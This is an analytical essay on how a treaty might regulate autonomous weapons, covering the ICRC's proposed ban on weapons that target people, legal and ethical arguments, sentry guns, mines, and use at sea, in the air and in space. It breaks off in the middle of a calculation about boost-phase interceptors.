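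During negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, some governments wanted to exempt submunitions with a low failure rate, such as 1 per cent. Tests had suggested that Israel's M85 submunition, which has a self-destruct mechanism, failed about 1 per cent of the time or less. But a 2007 study by Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation, and its partners found a failure rate of about 10 per cent in southern Lebanon. The final treaty sets no permitted failure rate and relies instead on design features that an inspector can check. The error rates that manufacturers report for autonomous weapons may also be too low, which makes them a risky basis for regulation.

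### Whether figures would suit autonomous weapons

The experts who have until 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons could try to include figures, such as a maximum search time of 30 minutes, as the rules on mines and cluster munitions do.

A military lawyer could object that a single limit would be wrong almost everywhere. In the model, a 30-minute limit would forbid the two-hour desert search, which has 0.04 expected wrong matches, but permit a search in the town with 50 expected wrong matches. The limit might even make matters worse, because a commander who kept to it could claim she had done what the treaty required. A mine's lifespan is easier to regulate, since a mine that has destroyed itself is harmless wherever it lies.

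The objection seems right about a single limit on time or area, but it does not apply to features of the weapon itself. A treaty could require, for example, that no more than one munition in 1,000 remain able to attack ten minutes after its set time, or fly more than 500 metres outside its set area. Commanders would still choose the time and area, but the requirement would ensure that weapons reliably kept to those limits, which matters in a desert as much as in a town.

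A treaty could set different ceilings on time and area for populated and unpopulated places, and state that staying below them is never sufficient. Similarly, a driver who hits someone in thick fog cannot excuse himself by saying he was within the speed limit. The treaty could also require commanders to set a time, an area and a maximum number of attacks for every mission and to record their reasons. Even if the treaty set no ceilings, investigators could compare these records with what happened.

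A ceiling on the expected number of wrong matches would be less sensible, although that number matters most in the model. Governments would be reluctant to write down an acceptable number of mistaken attacks on civilians, and a commander who wanted to use the weapon could meet the ceiling by assuming fewer civilian vehicles.

Checking compliance would be harder than with mines. An inspector can take a mine apart to find its self-destruct mechanism, but the boundary of a search area usually exists only in software. Türkiye said on the last evening that nothing in the GGE's report should require states to share source code or training data, and other arms producers are likely to agree. Inspectors could still test finished munitions without seeing the code. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than one in 1,000 ignores its time limit, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.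 They could test the timers on a workbench, which would avoid the expense of using up a munition in each trial. Testing whether a munition stays inside its area while an enemy jams its satellite navigation would take real flights, and no government is likely to pay for 3,000 of them.

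## Whether weapons may select people as targets

A munition that stops on time and stays within its area can still attack the wrong kind of target. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit the kinds of target these weapons may attack.

### The two rules

The ICRC proposed wording for two such limits in August 2026. The first would ban autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", such as a mine that explodes under a footstep. It would also ban those whose target profile "otherwise represents" people, such as a drone that searches for the heat signature of a walking soldier. The second would allow autonomous weapons to target only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

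The idea behind the shorter rule had been in the GGE's drafts for some time. Article 36 (2025) describes a draft that restricted use to objects that are military objectives by nature, which it says was meant to address weapons that target people. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 restricted use to "military objects" instead, which is not a defined term in IHL. A government could read the term as covering any military objective, including a hotel where troops are sleeping. By August 2026 the draft no longer contained the restriction.

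Neither the December text nor the August draft included a ban on targeting people, although Acheson reported that some participants asked for one in January. The chair did not mention such a ban when he listed the main changes to his draft on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript.

The ICRC needs its ban on autonomous weapons that target people even if another rule limits these weapons to objects that are military by nature. A soldier is not an object, but a government could still argue that a soldier in uniform is a military objective by nature, because Additional Protocol I defines military objectives only "in so far as objects are concerned" and lawyers often count combatants as military objectives too.

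### Why a bus is riskier than a tank

Many military objectives are civilian objects most of the time. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Another is the bus from its August paper, which returns to civilian service before the strike.

Suppose a town has 200 buses and the army borrows ten of them, each for six hours a day. On average, 2.5 buses are carrying troops at any moment, so a weapon that attacked any bus it found would hit a lawful target about once in 80 attacks. A weapon that could read number plates and attacked only the ten buses the army uses would do better, but it would still be wrong three times out of four, because those buses spend 18 hours a day in civilian service. These figures are invented, but the problem is general, because sensors can identify a bus correctly without detecting whether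 the army is using it at the time.

Targets that qualify by their purpose are harder still, because someone has to work out what the enemy intends to do with them. Additional Protocol I presumes that an object that normally serves civilians is civilian when there is doubt. A tank raises these questions much less often, and it looks and sounds different from most civilian vehicles. The ICRC makes the same point about a military submarine and a merchant ship.

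Even tanks and troop carriers are not completely safe targets for an autonomous weapon. The American M113 troop carrier has an ambulance version with nearly the same hull, and a red cross painted on the side does not change how it appears on radar. A crew may also have abandoned a tank, or the attacker's own side may have captured it.

The rule would also have a military disadvantage. Both armies in Ukraine have moved soldiers and ammunition in civilian vans and pickups. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack these vehicles, however many soldiers were inside. A person could still select a van and send a guided missile or a piloted drone at it, so the army would lose only one way of attacking it. The disadvantage would be greatest where jamming made piloted drones useless.

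### Surrender, wounds and civilians who fight

The ICRC's legal argument for banning weapons that target people has four premises:

1. An attacker may target a person only if that person is an enemy fighter who is still able and willing to fight, or a civilian who is taking part in the fighting at that time.
2. This can change within seconds, and often depends on what a gesture means or what someone intends.
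3. A target profile is a general description that engineers write beforehand, so it cannot capture all the signs that a person is protected.
4. Whoever activates the weapon does not know which person will trigger it, and so cannot make this judgement on the weapon's behalf.

For these reasons, the ICRC sees a significant risk of unlawful killing in realistic combat. It adds that if an army used large numbers of such weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury, the attack might also violate the ban on fighting to leave no survivors.

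The examples in its position paper are mostly about ambiguity. The movements of a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands can resemble those of a soldier about to shoulder a rifle. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is taking part in the fighting if he wants to help the enemy, but not if he wants to sell them.

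People can often resolve such ambiguity because they can improvise. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that was about to attack him. Although no manual had described such an exchange, the drone's operators understood that he wanted to surrender, dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to Ukrainian lines.

The law does not require attackers to notice every surrender. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a person who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" to be out of the fight. A gunner 20 kilometres away does not break this rule if a soldier raises his hands while the shell is in the air. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that the same reasoning can cover an autonomous weapon if there is little time to surrender between launch and impact. The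 argument is much weaker for a drone that searches for soldiers for two hours, because many of them may surrender or be wounded in that time, and the user chose a weapon that might not recognise that they had.

The premise about target profiles is the weakest because it depends on technology. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not fire first to save itself, so it can wait for a closer look, and it does not act out of fear or revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 survey by US Army medical staff in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

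The survey shows that soldiers set a lower standard than people in this debate sometimes assume. It does not show that a machine would do better, which Arkin presented as a research hypothesis for narrow missions, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. Image recognition has improved enormously since then. Software can probably now recognise raised hands in clear video quite reliably, so it would be unwise to base a permanent ban on the claim that machines cannot do this. Recognising a wounded man under a blanket through a cheap heat sensor at 400 metres is much harder. Enemies would also learn which gestures stop the weapon and pretend to surrender, and its owners would then be tempted to make it less likely to hold fire.

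Engineers could avoid some of the ICRC's hardest cases by limiting which people the weapon can attack. It might attack only people who carried a rifle, wore an enemy uniform and were moving towards friendly positions, and hold fire in every doubtful case. Its targeting would then not depend on why a civilian stole weapons. Such limits would reduce mistakes, but they would also make the weapon less useful, especially against guerrillas without uniforms, and its users would decide how far to loosen the limits when they began losing.

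So the legal argument supports a ban on the weapons armies could plausibly use soon, but it could allow an exception for a machine that passed difficult tests. The ICRC would not make that exception, partly for ethical reasons, although its position paper otherwise does not cover ethics.

### Death by sensor match

The ICRC (2026) describes the ethical problem as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised a similar objection in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council and later developed it into an argument about human dignity.

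The argument starts from the premises that an enemy soldier is a person whose life matters, even when it is lawful to kill him, and that respect for him requires somebody to consider whether he should die. When an autonomous weapon matches a heat shape to a profile, nobody considers this. The software processes him as it would a crate of the right temperature, and the commander who launched the weapon did not know that he was there. If this is true, the weapon treats him as an object, which is wrong even if he was a lawful target and died instantly.

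The usual reply is that armies have long killed people in this impersonal way. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it. Being killed by a shell may be no more dignified than being killed by a drone that recognised the victim's outline. If respect requires someone to consider each individual, most artillery fire is wrong too, and few people who want to ban autonomous weapons believe that.

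A defender of the dignity argument can weaken the requirement. The crew's commander at least believed that enemy soldiers were in that trench at that moment and decided to attack them, whereas nobody decided to attack the people a drone might find. This difference is real but sometimes small, because armies have often shelled crossroads at night in case someone was passing.

Mines are a better comparison because nobody knows who will step on one. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because mines killed and maimed civilians for decades after wars had ended, not because a mine shows disrespect to the soldier who steps on it. The ban therefore supports the dignity argument less than it seems to. The ICRC also points to bans on blinding lasers and on bullets that explode inside the body, which protect people more than objects. These bans are weak precedents for a rule about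 how a weapon selects its target, because they concern the injuries a weapon causes, and a bullet from an automatic gun makes the same wound as one from a soldier's rifle.

The dignity argument is hardest to accept when protecting dignity would mean more deaths. Suppose 30 soldiers would die in a battle if the enemy's guns selected targets automatically, and 50 if human gunners did. Someone who prefers human gunners must explain to the 20 additional soldiers why the way the enemy decides to kill them matters more than whether they die. There may be an answer, since people accept some deaths to avoid torture, for example. But torture victims experience what is done to them, while a soldier killed instantly by a bullet may never know whether a person aimed it.

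### Who answers for a death

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for deaths. He then asked who that could be if an intelligent weapon chose a target and committed what would otherwise be a war crime.

The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could make such mistakes, and cannot predict everything a learning machine will do. The officer who sent it out did not control its choice, so punishing her for it seems unfair. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. If these are the only candidates for blame and none fits, nobody can fairly answer for the death, and using the weapon is wrong. Sparrow compared such machines with child soldiers, who act too independently for others to fully control them, but whom it would be unfair to hold fully responsible.

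Many military lawyers answer by citing command responsibility. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not do what they feasibly could to prevent it. The rule does not literally cover autonomous weapons, because a weapon is not a subordinate, but a commander who launches one is herself the attacker. The ICRC likewise says that a human always decides to carry out the attack. A commander who knew that the weapon shot three in every hundred people who surrendered to it can fairly be held responsible for using it anyway.

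If she had good reason to think the weapon was safe and it killed a prisoner because of an unforeseeable fault, perhaps nobody deserves punishment. The same is true when a well-maintained missile loses a fin and hits a house. Sparrow's argument requires someone to blame even in cases that people normally accept as accidents.

A more serious gap appears when several people each know too little. A test engineer might note on page 90 of a report that the software misreads kneeling figures. An official might approve the weapon without reading that far, and the commander might never receive the report. Each would have been careless, but most war crimes under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court require intent and knowledge. The Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado shows that this gap can arise without a fully autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) is right to list weaker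 accountability among its concerns, but better records, named officials and a duty to investigate would close much of the gap. States can also owe compensation when no individual is guilty.

Another reason not to base the ban on Sparrow's argument is that it applies equally to an autonomous weapon that destroys a school bus by mistake. The argument therefore gives no special reason to prohibit weapons that select people while allowing those that select vehicles.

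### A machine better than any soldier

Suppose a machine distinguished lawful targets from protected people better than any soldier. If soldiers wrongly shot 20 of every 1,000 wounded or surrendering enemies they met, and the machine shot two, Arkin could argue that the ban leads to avoidable deaths.

He would be right if everything else stayed the same, but an army might use the machine far more often than it used soldiers, because the machine might be cheap and would not put the army's own soldiers at risk. If machines met 10,000 wounded or surrendering people instead of 1,000, they would wrongly kill 20, as many as the soldiers did. A lower error rate therefore justifies the weapon only if the weapon does not increase fighting by a similar factor.

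If the machine never made a mistake, the legal argument about surrender, wounds and civilians would no longer apply, although a person would still have to judge whether the expected harm to bystanders was excessive. Sparrow's argument would also be much weaker, because misidentification would cause no wrongful deaths and the commander would answer for starting the attack. The dignity argument would still apply in full, because it holds that killing someone on the basis of a sensor match is wrong in itself, however accurate the match.

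Misuse is also still a danger, and arguably a better reason for the ban than dignity. The ICRC warns that states might use these weapons in policing, where human rights law allows potentially lethal force only as a last resort, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them. Greater accuracy would not prevent misuse, because an accurate machine still targets whoever fits the profile its owner provides. A government that wanted to kill everyone who crossed a square after curfew would find a perfect machine more useful than an unreliable one. Replacing soldiers with these weapons would also remove a safeguard, since soldiers sometimes refuse such orders. In August 1991, officers of the Soviet Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

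This argument justifies preventing the weapon's development and spread, but it doesn't show that every use would be wrong. The argument also depends on how much easier an autonomous weapon would make large-scale killing, since police forces and dictators can already misuse rifles. Such killing would probably become much easier, because one person could do what now takes hundreds.

### Crewed tanks and the soldiers beside them

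A tank usually has a crew of three or four, and a weapon that destroys it will often kill them. The ICRC's ban does not cover such a weapon because its target profile represents the tank. The legal argument supports this distinction fairly well, since a tank's status is more stable than a person's. The dignity argument does not support it, because nobody considers whether the crew should die, and the software registers even less about them than about a soldier whose heat shape it has matched.

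Crews can surrender too. In 1991 Iraqi tanks entered the Saudi town of Khafji with their turrets turned backwards and swung them forward when the fighting began. Some people accused the crews of faking surrender, but the Pentagon's report on the war concluded that a reversed turret was not a recognised sign of surrender. If trained soldiers could disagree about whether a crew was surrendering, the by-nature rule only reduces the problem of surrender.

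A weapon that attacks an armoured vehicle may also kill five soldiers standing beside it, and IHL does not count lawful combatants as incidental harm. The ICRC's ban allows this attack because the vehicle, not the soldiers, triggered the weapon. It would probably allow the attack even if the commander mainly wanted to kill the soldiers and knew that they gathered around their vehicles at night. It makes sense to base the ban on the trigger, because a ban based on the commander's motives would be almost impossible to enforce. However, the ban then protects soldiers only when they are away from their equipment.

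A government could exploit this with a profile for something soldiers carry. A military rifle is an object that is military by nature, but a drone that searched for rifles would in practice target the people holding them. The words "otherwise represents one or more persons" should cover such a profile, since a rifle moving at chest height is almost always carried by a person. A military radio is a harder case, because it might be in a soldier's backpack or in an empty truck. A treaty would be clearer if it also prohibited profiles based on objects people normally wear or carry.

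### Border sentry guns

Sentry guns come closer than most existing weapons to what the ICRC wants to ban. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) wrote that South Korea and Israel had deployed autonomous weapons along their borders that detect approaching people and can "respond with lethal force". He relied on press articles from 2006 and 2011, which are better evidence of what manufacturers said the guns could do than of how soldiers used them.

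Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1, which South Korea presented in 2006, combined a machine gun with cameras and software that tracked people. It could call out for a password, and some press accounts said it could recognise raised arms as surrender. South Korea tried it in the demilitarised zone in 2010. Accounts differ on whether it had an automatic firing mode, but a company spokesman said that year that it could not fire by itself at people it detected. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, built the larger Super aEgis II, which it said could detect a person more than two kilometres away. DoDAAM told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that a person now had to enter a password before the gun could shoot, because customers had asked for safeguards. There seems to be no public record of either gun killing anyone.

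Soldiers in a control room operate Israel's remote guns along the Gaza fence. They watch the camera picture and fire after a commander approves, so the guns are not autonomous when used this way. Israeli newspapers have described soldiers killing people with them. On 7 October 2023, Hamas drones dropped explosives on some of the guns and on communications towers before fighters broke through the fence. An army could conclude that its next guns should keep firing when they lose the link to their operators, which would remove human approval when confusion is greatest.

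The technology has also moved into policing. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that Israel had installed remote guns that fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets above a refugee camp in the West Bank. Soldiers still decided when to shoot, but software tracked people, and the ICRC worries about this kind of spread.

The case for letting a gun fire at people automatically may be strongest in the Korean demilitarised zone, but even there such a gun could kill someone who is trying to surrender. The zone has fences and warning signs, very few civilians enter it, and anyone who crosses at night may be an infiltrator. Some of those who cross, however, are defectors. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier climbed the fences unnoticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to surrender. An automatic gun might have detected him and killed him.

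A sentry gun that physically cannot fire without a person's approval would remain lawful under the ICRC's proposal. A gun with an automatic mode would probably be banned, even if its owner promised not to use that mode. The GGE chair explained the definition in terms of what a weapon can do, and the ICRC's ban covers weapons "designed or used" to attack people. On the most natural reading, the owner would have to remove the automatic mode rather than leave it switched off.

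### Anti-personnel mines and the states that left the ban

The ICRC took some of its wording from the Mine Ban Convention of 1997, which defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The two texts differ in several ways:

| | Mine Ban Convention | ICRC's proposed ban |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Munitions placed under, on or near the ground or another surface | All autonomous weapons |
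| Trigger | A person's presence, proximity or contact | The same, or a target profile that otherwise represents people |
| Design or use | Design | Design or use |
| Prohibited acts | Use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention and transfer | Development and use |
| Weapons that a person fires by remote control | Allowed | Allowed |

The ICRC's paragraph closes a gap by referring to use. States have argued for years over anti-vehicle mines with tripwires or very sensitive fuses, because their makers designed them for vehicles but a person can set them off. But the paragraph does not mention stockpiling or transfer, so a negotiator would probably want to add both.

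Mines are also easier to inspect than drones. An inspector can measure the weight that sets off a mine, which is typically about 5 to 25 kilogrammes for an anti-personnel mine and well over 100 for most anti-vehicle mines. A drone that targets tanks and one that targets people might differ only in the file that holds the target profile. A ban on weapons that select people as targets could therefore stop armies from openly buying, testing and training with them, but it could not guarantee that nobody would load a profile for people during a war.

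A state that feels threatened may leave such a ban. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia left the Mine Ban Convention on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Their governments argued that they needed every available means of slowing an invasion. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the convention does not provide for suspension and does not let a state's withdrawal take effect while it is at war. Several other members objected.

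The ICRC draws a different lesson from past weapons bans. It says the most successful ones came before armies had used the weapons, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, because no army had to give up a weapon it relied on. Mines, by contrast, were already part of most armies' plans. This is a good argument for acting early, but blinding lasers may also have been easy to give up because they offered little that other weapons did not. A cheap drone that needs no radio link to find soldiers could be much more valuable.

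It may already be too late to act before weapons that select people as targets are used. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used what it called lethal autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not establish whether the drones had selected people by themselves or whether anyone had died.

The five states that left the Mine Ban Convention are still parties to the CCW's mines protocol, which generally allows them to lay long-lasting anti-personnel mines only in areas that they mark, fence and monitor. No treaty has a comparable rule for automatic guns on the same border. The Mine Ban Convention never covered such guns, because they are not munitions that explode when someone approaches, so a country could install them without leaving any treaty.

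## How sea, air, land and space change the case

An autonomous weapon that is fairly safe in one place can be dangerous in another. Mines and automatic guns on a border stay where their owner put them, and the owner can fence the ground around them, but nobody can fence most of the places where other autonomous weapons operate. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) therefore start with the place and the mission in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, a set of fictional military situations from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, and only then introduce an autonomous weapon as one possible means. They note that the GGE's draft of June 2026 made "operational context" one factor in deciding how much human judgement and control is appropriate.

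### What matters about a place

A commander choosing a weapon needs to know how many civilians and civilian objects are in the area, how fast that changes, how distinct military targets look, whether she can communicate with the weapon, and how well she can observe the area beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues add whether the user can control the area, for instance by keeping civilians out, and how much an enemy can interfere.

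The speed of change is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the commander knows that the target area is empty, and so is a belt 30 kilometres wide around it. The time before a civilian can arrive is

time = width of the belt ÷ speed of travel

A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour takes six hours to cross the 30-kilometre belt. A cargo ship at 15 knots takes a little over an hour, a car at 60 kilometres an hour takes half an hour, and an airliner at 900 kilometres an hour takes two minutes. An empty area of sky is therefore the least likely to stay empty, unless somebody has closed it to traffic. The formula is useless in a city because people are already there, indoors.

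The table gives rough judgements for a typical case.

| Place | Civilians | Speed of change | Military targets | Contact with the weapon | Observation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | Few ships, some with thousands aboard | Hours | Warships fairly distinct | Good unless jammed | Fair |
| Busy strait | Many ships | Minutes | Warships mixed with merchant ships | Good unless jammed | Good |
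| Deep water | Very few | Days | Submarines distinct from ships, less so from each other | Almost none | Poor |
| Closed airspace | Almost none | Minutes, if someone strays | Fairly distinct | Good unless jammed | Good |
| Civil air route | Many | Minutes | Easy to confuse on radar | Good unless jammed | Good |
| Desert | Few | Hours | Distinct | Good unless jammed | Good |
| Front line | Few, but many wounded | Seconds to hours | Distinct from civilian objects, less so from friendly forces | Poor | Good, but soon out of date |
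| City | Very many | Seconds | Often indistinct | Patchy | Poor indoors |

Every environment has at least one drawback. Deep water has hardly any civilians, but nobody can recall the weapon, while a busy strait is easy to observe but full of people.

### Merchant ships and warships

An enemy warship is a military objective by nature wherever it sails, but a merchant ship normally is not, even if it flies the enemy's flag. The San Remo Manual, in which lawyers and naval officers restated the law of war at sea in 1994, sets out when a merchant ship becomes a military objective. The manual is not a treaty, though many navies draw on it. Dahl (2026), in *International Military Manuals as Sources of Law or Guidance for Best Practice*, recalls that lawyers took for granted that general concepts from Additional Protocol I, such as the military objective, could apply more widely.

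Under the manual, a navy may attack an enemy merchant ship that sails in convoy with enemy warships or carries enemy troops. If it suspects a neutral ship of carrying contraband or running a blockade, it must first warn the ship, and may attack only if the ship then intentionally and clearly refuses to stop, or resists a search or capture. Persi Paoli and colleagues also treat blockade, neutrality and capture as rules that naval law adds to the general ones.

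An autonomous weapon could broadcast a warning to stop, but it would then have to judge whether a tanker that sails on is refusing or has a broken radio. It could not board the tanker to inspect the cargo, or move the crew to safety before sinking the ship. The rules for blockades depend on two crews being able to talk to each other, so it makes little sense to let an unattended weapon enforce a blockade.

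Recognising a warship is a more promising task for an autonomous weapon. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting described an American missile, the LRASM, that flies to a location and then uses its own sensors to determine its target. Warships have distinctive shapes and radars, and in mid-ocean there may be nothing else nearby. The task is harder in the Strait of Malacca, where roughly 250 ships pass through each day.

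Large merchant ships must also carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's name, position and course by radio. A weapon could receive these broadcasts, but AIS has no reliable protection against forgery. A crew can switch it off or type in a false name, and other people can fake whole voyages. In June 2021, AIS data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while a webcam showed both ships in port at Odesa.

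The law allows a warship to pose as a cargo ship if it shows its true flag before it attacks, but never as a hospital ship. Enemy warships could therefore use false merchant signals to escape an autonomous weapon that spared every ship sending one. A weapon that attacked every ship without a signal would hit fishing boats, many of which carry no transmitter. A missing signal should never count as evidence that a ship is an enemy. The safer design uses a merchant signal only as a reason to hold fire, which means that some warships will escape.

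### Under water

Radio hardly works under water because seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. At a frequency of 1 megahertz, a signal loses almost two thirds of its strength every 25 centimetres. At 20 kilohertz, which some navies use to reach submarines, it loses the same share every 1.8 metres, so about one part in 22,000 remains after 18 metres. Such low frequencies also carry little information and need enormous transmitters, so a weapon on the seabed could not use them to send back a picture or a request for permission.

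Sound travels much farther underwater than radio, but at only about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes 20 seconds to cover 30 kilometres. Noise may garble the message, and the enemy can hear it. Some torpedoes avoid these problems by using a cable. The speaker on torpedoes at the ICRC meeting said that the Sea Hake stays connected by cable to an operator, who can redirect it. The lighter MU90 has no such connection, but its programming keeps it below a certain depth. If that works, ships on the surface are safe from it, however its software classifies them.

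The American Mark 60 CAPTOR, a mine with a torpedo inside, had no cable or other communication link. The ICRC speaker said that nobody could communicate with such mines after laying them, even to update their target signatures. Submarines, ships or aircraft dropped CAPTOR in deep water, where it anchored itself to the seabed and, after a delay, began listening for submarines. According to *MK 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by the association for the US Navy patrol squadron VP-4, the mine ignored surface craft and the sounds of friendly submarines.

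The CAPTOR mine compared the sounds it detected with stored acoustic signatures, the patterns of sound made by a vessel's propellers and machinery. FAS's *Propelled Warhead* says that mines of this type detect a target by listening, then locate it with active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound. A US Navy patent, *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system* (Sondheimer, 1974), describes a similar design in which active sonar also helps classify the target. The casing then opens and releases a torpedo that finds the target by itself.

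The speaker was confident that libraries of signatures would help keep such weapons from sinking civilian ships. That seems plausible, since a container ship sounds very different from a submarine. Telling one navy's submarines from another's is harder. Greece and Turkey both operate German-designed Type 209 submarines, and Russia has sold its Kilo class to several countries, so a signature may identify a submarine's class but not its owner. Some navies can tell individual boats apart, but only those they have recorded closely enough. The likely victim of a mistake is therefore a neutral submarine with several dozen sailors aboard, and its government might take the sinking for a deliberate attack.

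A naval mine can remain active after fighting stops. If a navy lays a mine with a 60-day battery and a ceasefire begins 20 days later, the mine can still sink a submarine during the first 40 days of the ceasefire. Engineers could reduce this danger by making the mine go dormant unless it receives a coded sound signal every few days. An enemy who drowned out the signal would only make the mine dormant, but an enemy who copied it could keep the mine active.

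Janes reports that the US Navy has retired its CAPTOR mine and is developing a replacement, Hammerhead, to detect, classify and defeat submarines over a larger area. Covering a larger area helps the navy that lays the mine, but that area will probably include more vessels that the navy did not expect.

### The rules of 1907

States faced a cruder version of this problem after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when drifting mines continued to sink ships and kill fishermen after the fighting had ended. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 was their answer, and it is one of the earliest legal limits on weapons that strike with nobody present. It treats different devices differently:

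| Device or situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine | Must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it |
| Anchored contact mine | Must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose |
| Torpedo | Must become harmless if it misses |
| Mines off enemy coasts and ports | Not for the sole purpose of intercepting commercial shipping |
| Anchored mines that nobody watches any longer | The state must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit |
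| End of the war | Each state must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid |

The convention allows anchored mines to stay active without supervision because sailors who have been told where the mines are can avoid them. It is stricter about drifting mines because nobody can mark their positions on a chart. Even then, the legal requirements for an unattended weapon depended on whether its owner could say where it would be.

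Some of the convention's wording is weak, because a government could usually claim a purpose besides stopping trade and could decide for itself when military needs allowed a warning. The rules on mines also cover only those that explode on contact, so they did not cover the magnetic mines of the Second World War and do not cover CAPTOR, which uses sonar. But the rule on torpedoes would apply to the torpedo that CAPTOR releases.

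The International Court of Justice has since extended the duty to warn beyond the text of the 1907 convention. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for mines in the Corfu Channel that killed more than 40 British sailors, because Albania must have known of the mines and had warned nobody. In 1986 it found that the United States had broken the principles behind the convention by mining Nicaraguan waters without notice. Neither ruling depended on how the mines recognised ships, so a duty to announce the danger zone could also apply to a modern seabed weapon, though navies that hide such weapons to surprise submarines will object.

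### Open sky and air routes

An anti-aircraft weapon may be able to work safely in airspace that a government has closed to civil flights, as Ukraine did in February 2022. Boulanin and colleagues mention declaring and enforcing exclusion zones at sea and in the air, but add that a weapon's users must still judge each attack. For example, an airliner could stray into a closed zone because of a navigation fault, and the users would still need to avoid attacking it.

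Governments also lose money and prestige when they close airspace, so they tend to do it late or only in part. When a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board, Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern war zone only up to 32,000 feet. The plane was at 33,000 feet. People fired that missile, but an automatic launcher programmed on the assumption that no civilian aircraft were present would have been just as dangerous.

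Most aircraft on civil routes answer radio queries about their identity, fly at predictable heights and file flight plans, which gives a weapon more information than it gets almost anywhere on land. But that information has to arrive in time, and an air-defence battery near an airport may have only a minute or two between an airliner's appearance on radar and a missile launch. It is reasonable to allow automatic fire at anything that looks like a missile over a closed desert range, but to forbid it near a working airport, even with the same radar and software.

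### Desert, front line and city

An empty stretch of desert may be the easiest place on land to use an autonomous weapon. Tanks stand out in sensor data, aircraft can observe the area first, and the desert had by far the fewest mistakes in the search-area model. But armies in a desert go to the same roads and wells where people gather.

The front line is harder to judge. Most civilians leave, but about a thousand people were still living in Avdiivka, in eastern Ukraine, shortly before Russian forces took it in February 2024. Wounded and surrendering soldiers are also more common there. A weapon that attacks only tanks avoids some of this danger, but both armies in Ukraine use versions of the Soviet T-72. Software that recognised a T-72 perfectly would identify a military objective by nature, but not which army it belonged to. Crews paint signs on their tanks to tell them apart, but mud can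 hide the signs and a heat sensor may not detect them. An attacker could keep the search area well behind enemy lines, where friendly tanks are unlikely to be, but more civilians live there.

In a city, even perfect target recognition is not enough to protect civilians. Correctly identifying a tank parked against a block of flats does not show how many people are in the flats. Buildings also block radio, so an operator may lose the picture just as a bus drives into the target area. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, the ICRC wants to allow autonomous weapons only where "civilians and civilian objects are not present". Taken literally, that would rule them out in cities and along much of the front line, but allow them in most of the deep sea and some desert.

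### Interceptors in orbit

The United States is considering weapons in space that would shoot down missiles soon after launch. They would be part of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that may cost $185 billion. In August 2026, the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said that 12 competing companies had finished the first of four test stages, according to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026). No intercept attempt is planned before June 2029. According to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, the first flight tests are planned for 2027 and procurement would begin in 2030 at the earliest.

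The Pentagon may never buy space-based interceptors. Guetlein told Congress in April that it would not produce interceptors for this early phase unless they were "affordable and scalable" (The Washington Times, 2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* describes them as no longer an intrinsic part of the shield. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that stopping ten intercontinental missiles launched almost at once would take about 7,800 interceptor satellites, according to Scientific American. So many are needed because satellites keep moving, and few are over the right place at any moment.

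Many of these interceptors would have to hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. That takes roughly three minutes for a missile with solid fuel and four for one with liquid fuel. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, sensors need 45 seconds to detect the missile and plot its course, and an interceptor averages 5 kilometres a second. The distance from which it can reach the missile is

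range = 5 × (180 − 45 − decision time)

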